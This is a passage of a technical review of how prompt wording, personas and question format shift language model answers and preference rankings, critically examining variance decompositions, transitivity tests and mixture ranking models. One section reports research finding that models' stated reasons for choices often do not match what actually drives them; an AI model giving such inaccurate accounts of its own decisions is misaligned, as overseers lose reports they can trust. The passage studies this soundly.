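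Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts had a much larger effect. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the model for 41%, the combination of the two for 12% and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4% and repeated runs for 34%.

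The 36% is a main effect, so a prompt that made one model more original tended to do the same for others. But several of the prompts asked for originality, for instance by telling the model to avoid generic ideas, and a model that complies is following an instruction. Haase and colleagues used only one object, so their design has no question term and can't show whether the same prompts would have the same effect with another object, such as a brick.

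### Why prompts sometimes seem not to matter

At the other extreme, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts. Messing crossed 200 questions with four prompts, three models and three temperatures, and ran each combination eight times. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts.

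The 2.7% is a share of the variance of the average score, whereas the brittleness score concerns single answers. Averaging over 200 questions and four prompts divides the question variance by 200, the main effect of wording by 4, and the interaction by 800. An interaction can therefore change many single answers and nearly vanish from the average. Messing's interaction between question and prompt also covers only effects the three models share, so if a wording helps one model on one question, that effect goes into the error term. The result is good evidence that these four prompts hardly change a benchmark score, but it provides little evidence about individual answers.

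The prompts' share of the variation also depends on which prompts Messing included. A fifth prompt, which Messing excluded, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the program cut them off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%.

Messing also had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, but the combination of wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. The same wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so these shifts largely cancelled out. Each judge's shift is an average over many responses, so it is a regular effect that an observer could learn. The observer would have to learn it separately for each judge, as with the formats and letter preferences that suit one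 model and not another.

The effect of a prompt can depend on the model and the item together. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned, and divided the squared difference between the two among its sources. The choice of prompt accounted for a median of 2%, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 58%. The combination of prompt and transcript accounted for almost nothing, but the combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%. Another 24% was a remainder that mixes the highest-order interaction with noise.

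Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the prompt is a weak and unreliable way to improve the ratings. The 14% does not necessarily mean that prompts change ratings in a way peculiar to each model and lesson, because it is based on squared errors. If a prompt raised all of one model's ratings by the same amount, the errors would shrink for lessons that the model had rated too low and grow for those it had rated too high. This would count as a combined effect of model, prompt and transcript, even though the ratings shifted equally for every lesson. Whether that happened here depends on how Hardy and Kim standardised the ratings.

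The shares differ partly because some researchers divide the variation in single answers, while others divide the variation in average scores or errors. They also depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the variance within questions is 0.05. If an exam mixes very easy and very hard questions, the variance between questions might be 0.15, and the share within questions would be 25%. If the questions are all about equally hard, the variance between them might be 0.05, and the share would be 50%, although the model is no more sensitive to wording. A lower share in a commercial model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model changes fewer answers.

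### A bound on the size of a shift

A different approach is to look inside the model for the cause of the sensitivity. As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log probability of the next token, such as the letter of the correct option, as a function of this list. If two prompts have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, calculus gives an approximation for the difference in log probability:

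$\log \pi(y|h_1) - \log \pi(y|h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$

The gradient g lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line and works well only over short distances. The product on the right equals the length of g, times the distance between the hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so

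$|\log \pi(y|h_1) - \log \pi(y|h_0)| \le \|g\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the log probability can change by at most 2, so the probability could rise or fall by a factor of up to 7.4. With a cosine of 0.5 the log probability rises by 1, with −0.5 it falls by 1, and with 0 it doesn't change. The bound leaves out the cosine, which alone determines whether the log probability rises or falls.

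Liu and Chu tested 11 models of at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates that word the same question differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a question grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers move pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because their layers push prompts with the same meaning apart.

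The comparison between the image classifier and the language models isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses the raw distances, which can grow simply because the numbers get larger. Their finding that prompts with similar meanings end up far apart is also hard to reconcile with their approximation, which requires the two hidden states to be close. They justify the approximation by noting that the prompts have similar meanings.

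Liu and Chu tested the bound against behaviour using an existing measure, PromptSensiScore. For each question, it compares every pair of templates and counts how often the model is right with one and wrong with the other. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to have a higher score. This is weak evidence, because no family had more than three models and Llama 3.2 had only two.

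They also ran an experiment in which they replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the swap, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they made the swap a quarter of the way through, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This shows that the hidden state carries much of the difference, though some reduction was expected because the model computes its output from the final hidden state alone, and a swap there would remove the difference completely.

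The bound does agree with other evidence about which edits cause large changes. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. In the Meta study, word-level errors also did more harm than paraphrases in every model.

In nine of the 11 models Liu and Chu tested, the template accounted for more of the variance in the next token's score than the question did. This seems to show a large main effect, but the template could still hardly affect which answer the model chooses. If a template raised or lowered the scores of all the letters together, the model would still prefer the same option. This could easily happen here, since some templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter more likely to come next, and others stop after the last option.

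### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models by hiding words in the question. Their "interactions" are between words, and are different from the interaction between question and wording above. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure this joint effect, Qin and colleagues compute the log odds of the correct answer, v, with different words hidden:

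I(green, hand) = v(both shown) − v(only "green" shown) − v(only "hand" shown) + v(neither shown)

If these four values were 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the joint effect would be 1.7. The same calculation works for larger groups of words, and the effects of all the groups add up exactly to the model's output. This is true of any function, even a table filled in by coin tosses, so it doesn't show that a model computes its output this way. A more informative result is that the largest 3% to 5% of the effects alone reproduced the outputs with little error.

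Qin and colleagues then compared the effects under five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each important group of words, they divided the change in its effect by the average size of the two values. This gives 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect switches between helping and hurting the correct answer. The average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Even 1.27 is a large change, since an effect that kept its sign would have to grow or shrink more than fourfold to reach it.

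When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the important effects of individual word groups reversed. Most effects were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as instability that tests of a model's answers miss. It might also mean that these effects are an unreliable way to describe a model whose overall output is steady, particularly since they come from sentences with words missing.

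They found four factors that went with lower sensitivity:

- Models that developers had trained to follow instructions were almost always less sensitive than the base models they started from.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. This was still true when the number of weights in use was similar.
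- Worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually made the most difference.

All four mainly stabilised the effects of small groups of words, and these effects were already the steadiest. Effects that involved more than two thirds of the words remained highly sensitive. The same pattern appeared with open-ended requests and with paraphrases.

Models with lower scores on this measure also tended to give the same answer more often when the template changed, so the four factors probably affect behaviour too, though their effect isn't guaranteed. In the Meta study, worked examples made padding more harmful to Qwen3-8B, which lost 27 points with the examples and 16 without them. Larger open models also didn't have a consistently smaller share of variance within questions, although that share can stay the same while the amount of change falls.

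Neither the bound nor the word-group score predicts the direction of a shift, because both discard the sign. An observer could use them to choose a model whose answers are likely to change less, or to guess which edits will change the answers most. Liu and Chu's first equation and the effects of the individual word groups do have signs. But to calculate either for a new prompt, the observer has to run the model on that prompt, and could then read the answer directly.

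## Whether inconsistent preferences come from one ranking or several

Researchers also ask models for value judgements, such as which of two people a driverless car should hit. These questions have no answer key, but the answers can still contradict one another. A model may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Researchers have offered three explanations for a model's inconsistent preferences. The model may have one ranking and depart from it at random. It may have no stable ranking, so that its answers depend on the form of the question. Or it may have several rankings, each consistent, and answer from a different one each time. An observer can learn a single ranking from the model's choices between some pairs of options and use it to predict choices between others, but if there are several rankings, the observer also needs to know which one the model is using.

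### One ranking with noise

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue for a single ranking. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times and showed each pair in both orders.

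They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a utility that varies at random around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ². The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \quad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$

Here Φ converts z into a probability using the normal distribution. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for the other option and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The ranking orders the options by their means, and the variances describe the noise.

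This model fitted the choices of large language models better than those of small ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. Random choices between the options in each pair would create cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

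The ranking also changed little across many versions of the prompt. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the question after long extracts from software projects. The mean utilities were highly correlated across versions.

When the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid, two rankings can correlate highly because they match at the extremes, even if they differ on many close pairs. Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations only with those of randomly generated rankings, which is a weak baseline. Larger changes to the prompt can also produce a different ranking. When the opening line identified a model as a particular politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

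Option order still affected close choices. When it had no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging the two orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit on held-out choices. This doesn't show that the letter expresses indifference, because averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the letter preference. Averaging also discards information that helps predict individual choices. On such a pair, the averaged utilities give only a 50% chance of predicting GPT-4o's choice, but a prediction based on its preference for "A" will usually be right.

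### Changing the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with surveys that researchers use to compare national cultures. On 180 opinion questions, they reversed the answer scale or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

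They also had the models rate job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten in pairs to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the number of points on the rating scale, the model's role (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), whether it rated the letters together or separately, and whether it had to give its reasons first. Each of these four changes was tested on six cultural dimensions, and the ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount in 14 of the 24 tests. The largest shift came from asking for reasons first, which moved the ratings for long-term against short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

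Despite the paper's title, these shifts don't look random. They appear in averages over many letters, like the shifts in the toy register model. An observer could therefore probably learn them from one batch of letters and predict them in the next, though Khan and colleagues did not test this. Their results do show that a single format is not enough to infer a model's values.

Khan and colleagues also tested extrapolation, meaning whether a model's position on a few cultural dimensions predicts its position on the rest. They had the models answer a survey as residents of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their answers. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of answers from real people, so this result is not specific to models.

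In the steering test, the models were asked to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, their answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' human answers were from each other. A prompt optimised by a program using examples reduced this ratio to 1.9. The comparison is probably too harsh on the models. The human answers appear to be national averages, which lie close together because averaging removes individual differences, while a model picks one option per question. Many individual people would also be far from every national average.

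The two papers conflict most directly on the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

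Khan and colleagues conclude that the way a question is asked largely constructs the preference. However, a model with a stable but weak ranking would give the same results if it declared a tie whenever the scale allowed one. Its ranking and its tendency to declare ties would both be regular, so an observer who knew both could predict its answers on either scale. Which of the two matters depends on the decision. For example, the ranking matters when a program has to send the only ambulance to one of two patients, because it cannot declare a tie.

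Models also give inconsistent dollar amounts when asked about value in different ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked how much the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and what price change would make the customer indifferent between two offers. If the customer would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, the customer should be indifferent when the first costs $50 more. The answers to the two kinds of question differed by large amounts, and averaging over repeated runs did not remove the difference. This is evidence against the models having a single dollar value for each item, but a model could have inconsistent dollar values and still rank the items consistently.

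Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured sampling noise and wording effects separately. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey, using 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated

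noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where the σs are the standard deviations between seeds, between prompts, and between the average answers of different models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with enough answers to calculate it. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

The ratio exaggerates the noise because it adds standard deviations. If seeds and prompts each contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models differ by 1, the ratio is 1.2, but combining the variances of independent sources would give 0.85. The ratio also rises when the models agree with one another, because σ_culture shrinks, so a model with very steady answers can fail on a question that all the models answer alike. The ratio therefore measures whether the survey distinguishes models, not whether an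 observer can predict one model's answer.

Even by this measure, stability varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 1 on all ten questions, while GPT-4o exceeded it on six and GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed very unstable when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, since 25 of 29 alternative prompts changed its answer. A caption in Nguyen and Ahmad's paper says these 25 answers differed from its answer to the baseline prompt. Elsewhere they say the 25 differed from its most common answer, but that is impossible given the standard deviation they report (1.23 on a ten-point scale). The baseline answer may therefore have been an outlier, with most of the other prompts in agreement.

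Under all 30 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. Such a model can't be placed on the survey's cultural map, but its refusals are highly predictable. Nguyen and Ahmad also point out that a model's answers can be consistent without reflecting anything like a culture.

### A test for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one noisy ranking could produce a model's choices. They used seven open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, and four tasks with 50 items each:

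- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a driverless car sacrifice? (The cases come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on moral dilemmas.)
- Which of two US cities has the larger population?
- Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each model received all 1,225 pairs of the fifty items in four wordings and both orders, with repeated runs of each. The wordings used two phrasings of the task, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian". Each item in a pair had a randomly chosen letter as its label.

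Suppose that each item has a fixed score, that every choice adds fresh noise from the same distribution to both scores, and that the higher total wins. The choices must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

$P(A \succ C) \ge \max(P(A \succ B), P(B \succ C))$

A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would be 15 percentage points too low, even though the preferences would contain no cycle and the obvious ranking would still be A, B, C.

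Real data will contain some shortfalls by chance, so Chawla and colleagues needed to know how many to expect:

1. They ordered the items by Borda count, which is the average rate at which an item beats the others.
2. For every three items in this order, they calculated the shortfall, counting it as zero if there was none, and took the average.
3. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their Borda counts. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. This is the null model, the nearest match to the data with a single ranking.
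4. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with the same number of runs per pair, and calculated the average shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order and still found an excess every time. The median excess across the eight ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The null model is only an approximation, which could account for the smallest excesses but probably not the larger ones.

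Choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity cannot come from a single ranking if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. If the noise varies more for some items than others, a single ranking can produce these violations. Suppose a model chooses between $101, $100 and a kayak, and the kayak's score varies greatly from run to run. The model nearly always chooses $101 over $100, and chooses $100 over the kayak 55% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose $101 over the kayak nearly always, but it does so only about 55% of the time because the extra dollar hardly matters.

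The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows this because it gives each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues count it among the models that their test rules out, but the test rules it out only if all the variances are equal. The same violation would appear if the score of money varied from run to run, since the scores of $100 and $101 would rise and fall together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such correlated noise from multiple rankings.

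A cycle in the majority choices would be stronger evidence against a single ranking, because neither unequal variances nor correlated normal noise can produce one. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They don't report how common such cycles are.

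The letters may also have caused some violations. As written, the procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model favours certain letters, as Zheng and colleagues found, the letters would push its choice on a pair the same way in every run, which could look like an inconsistent preference. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for this but didn't run it.

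### A mixture of rankings

Combining several consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

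Chawla and colleagues turned the idea into a mixture Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score θ and sets the probability of choosing i over j at σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The mixture has up to five sets of scores, called components. The model picks component k with probability πₖ, so the overall probability is

$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right]$

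Here αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks either option with equal probability. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.7 and scores i higher than j by 2, while another has a weight of 0.3 and scores j higher than i by 2. If α is 0.1 in both, the components choose i 84% and 16% of the time, and the mixture chooses i 64% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues counted the rankings by calculating the effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. Two components count as 2 if their weights are equal, and as about 1.4 if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

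| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

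The fitting procedure did not converge properly in the four cases marked with an asterisk. The highest values are also doubtful, because the mixture was limited to five components. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known components, it worked less well with five components than with fewer.

Some components are easy to interpret. In the human answers to the moral dilemmas, which came from many people, a component with 59% of the weight favored protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the human majority's. The two components of Gemma 3 12B matched neither human pattern.

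On factual tasks, the components look more like errors about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. One ranking with a very uncertain place for Denver might describe this better than several complete rankings of 50 cities.

Adding components to a mixture never worsens its best fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on held-out pairs. They divided the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and predicted the choice rates in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin toss. A preference for certain letters can't explain the gains, because each held-out pair had its own random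 letters.

The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the models had nearly a single ranking on the latter two tasks. Their table contradicts this, since it lists more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on populations. Where extra components don't improve prediction, there is little reason to believe they are real rankings. Chawla and colleagues also never compared the mixture with a single ranking that has a different variance for each item, which would test the mixture directly against Mazeika and colleagues' account.

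### Which ranking is active

Something other than multiple rankings must have produced many of the violations of strong stochastic transitivity, because they also occurred in eight cases where the fitted mixture had just one component. On the half-life task, OLMo 3 7B had one component and an excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had four components and an excess of 2.1 points.

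Even if the rankings are real, an observer may be unable to use them to predict a single choice reliably. Suppose a model has two rankings, weighted 60% and 40%, that disagree about a pair of items. An observer who knows the rankings and weights can predict exactly how often the model will choose each item, but the best guess about the next choice will be right only 60% of the time. This is below the two-thirds accuracy a partner needed in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

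The observer would do much better if some feature of the prompt selected the ranking. For instance, the model might rank jokes one way when asked for a professional comedian's opinion and another way when asked without a role. That would be good evidence for the coarse-categories reply. But the violations persisted when the wording and order were fixed, so these features don't fully determine which ranking is active. Any remaining switching happens between runs of the same prompt, so it is sampling noise, though it has structure.

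Wording could still change how often each ranking is active. Chawla and colleagues fitted each mixture to all the wordings and orders together, so some components may reflect differences between wordings. Estimating the weights separately for each wording would show whether they depend on wording. If a role reliably raised the weight of one ranking on new pairs, the observer could use this rule to predict rates.

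The data also can't show that a model ever follows one ranking for more than a single choice, because every comparison was a separate run. A researcher could ask for several comparisons in one run and check whether they form a consistent ranking more often than separate runs would suggest. Even then, the answers might be consistent only because the model adjusted later ones to fit earlier ones.

### Stated and acted priorities

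Another way to find out what guides a choice is to ask the model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reasons models gave with a rule fitted to their choices. Each problem offered two options, such as two drugs, described by four attributes. For drugs these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on all four attributes. The model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most.

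They tested four model families, each in two settings that differed in how much the model reasoned, on choices between drugs, public policies and pieces of software. For each model, setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems:

$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, from −2 to 2. The weight β_f measures how much that attribute matters, and β₀ measures any general preference for A. The model represents choices as the result of a single set of priorities plus noise.

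The rule predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems, which is probably close to the best possible. When Freedman and Toni varied the layout of a problem and repeated the runs, two responses to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time, so a rule that ignores the layout can't be right more than about 84% of the time.

The models' stated reasons matched the rule less well. In 61.0% of cases, the model named the attribute that had the most influence according to the rule. Part of this gap is automatic, because Freedman and Toni looked for the attribute that best supported the predicted choice. When the prediction was wrong, a model that named a point in favour of its actual choice could not match. If all the matches came from correct predictions, the models named the right attribute in about 76% of the correctly predicted cases. Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when two attributes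 had nearly equal influence. In a version of the analysis based on the actual choices, the mismatch rate was 42% in such cases and 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the rule and the model identified different attributes as the one that mattered, and deleted one attribute at a time from the prompt. Deleting the attribute the rule had identified changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. A model's past choices are therefore a better guide to what affects its decisions than its explanations are.

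Freedman and Toni call what they found a weak disposition, limited to local decisions. The rule meets the basic requirement for a readable disposition, since it is short, learnable from a few hundred problems and accurate on new ones. But the new problems had the same attributes, three levels and layouts as the old ones. The prompt also listed everything relevant to the choice in a form that a regression could use, which few real requests do.

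## Experiments with personas, tasks and tone

Real requests often specify a persona, task or tone, for example by asking for a nurse's opinion, a newspaper article or gentle advice. Changing any of these may justify a different answer, unlike a formatting change such as replacing a colon with a line break.

A predictable shift isn't necessarily an appropriate one. If a model did worse at algebra whenever its prompt included the line "Your name is Gustavo", an observer could easily learn the rule, but the effect would still be a fault. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that changes of role and task might be easier to predict than changes of layout because their meaning indicates how behavior should change, while the meaning of a colon, for example, does not. Anyone can predict, before seeing any answers, that telling a model to look for contradictions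 between two sentences should make it report more of them.

### Personas and factual questions

In the first large test of personas on factual questions, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open models 2,410 MMLU questions with 162 personas, from lawyers to mothers. No persona significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one, and some lowered it. Accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher with personas whose field matched the question than with the others.

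They then tried to predict which persona would work best for each question. Always choosing a persona that led to the right answer, if there was one, would have raised accuracy considerably. They trained several predictors on 70% of the questions and tested them on another 20%. One identified the question's subject and chose the persona that had done best in that subject. Another learned directly which personas suited which questions. Most predictors did only slightly better than choosing a persona at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

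The large possible gain doesn't show that there is a rule for matching personas to questions. If a model had only a 2% chance of answering a hard question correctly under each persona, independently of the others, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 162 personas produced the right answer. The failed predictions are more informative because they came from a proper held-out test. They count against a simple rule, though a small classifier trained on about 1,700 questions could have missed a subtle one.

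Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first stated what effects personas should have. An expert persona should not lower accuracy in its own field, a name or a favourite colour should change nothing, and personas with more education or closer expertise should do better. They then tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Names and colours caused more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

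For each task, the researchers reported the worst result from 12 names or six colours. This result differed significantly from the result without a persona on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The worst result from 12 names will be low partly by chance, so the lower percentages may mean little. But names and colours also reduced average accuracy across all models and tasks, a small, regular effect that is clearly a fault.

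The relevant attributes mostly affected accuracy in the direction a person would guess. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, each step towards narrower expertise by 0.8, and each step towards the right field by 0.2. These effects are too small to help predict a single answer. Unlike the effects of formats, some carried over between models. Expert personas helped or did no harm in history for all nine models, and hurt or did not help in physics and engineering.

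Even the direction of an expert persona's effect can differ between studies, so knowing only that a prompt names an expert is not enough to predict whether accuracy will rise, fall or stay the same. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that the shortest expert descriptions lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% and long ones lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

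### Personas and values

Personas have larger effects on opinions, where users have often asked for a different answer. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to check that these effects were more than ordinary sensitivity to wording. The study used seven models and five sets of questions, some factual and some about beliefs and values. Answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and every set.

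Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of personas from sampling noise. They had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, rating every item from 0 to 5, and ran each prompt ten times. The typical standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the noisiest models. The standard deviation between characters ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Changing the character therefore moved the ratings at least twice as much as repeating the prompt, even in the noisiest models. The temperature was only 0.1, which kept the noise low.

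This measure ignores direction, so a model whose ratings changed arbitrarily from character to character would also score highly on it. Ratings averaged over all 15 models are better evidence that the changes follow a rule. One character raised the weight given to authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered nearly everything. Costa and colleagues picked these three because their profiles were striking, but an average over 15 models would show little change if each model had reacted to the character in its own way.

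Sometimes having any persona at all changes a model's answers. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged people who had described their own moral dilemmas. GPT-4o blamed the narrator more with a persona than without one, while Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed the narrator less. An observer could learn which way each model shifts, but the shift has little to do with playing the part, since GPT-4o assigned more blame with every group of personas tested.

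Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that such shifts are swings around a stable centre, not random noise. They put 150,000 survey queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models and found that most advanced models had similar average values, with less variation than people in any one country. A stable centre helps to predict a model's average over many prompts but, as with the patchwork model, not necessarily its next answer.

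### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task without assigning the model a persona. They gave models a series of choices between two options, each in five deployment contexts. In four of these, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Those prompts named the task in a line at the top and, in another line after the options, instructed the model to reason within it. The fifth context, called neutral, contained only the question. The model wrote up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made over 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

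In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. Each model was given each pair 20 times in each order, for every trait and context.

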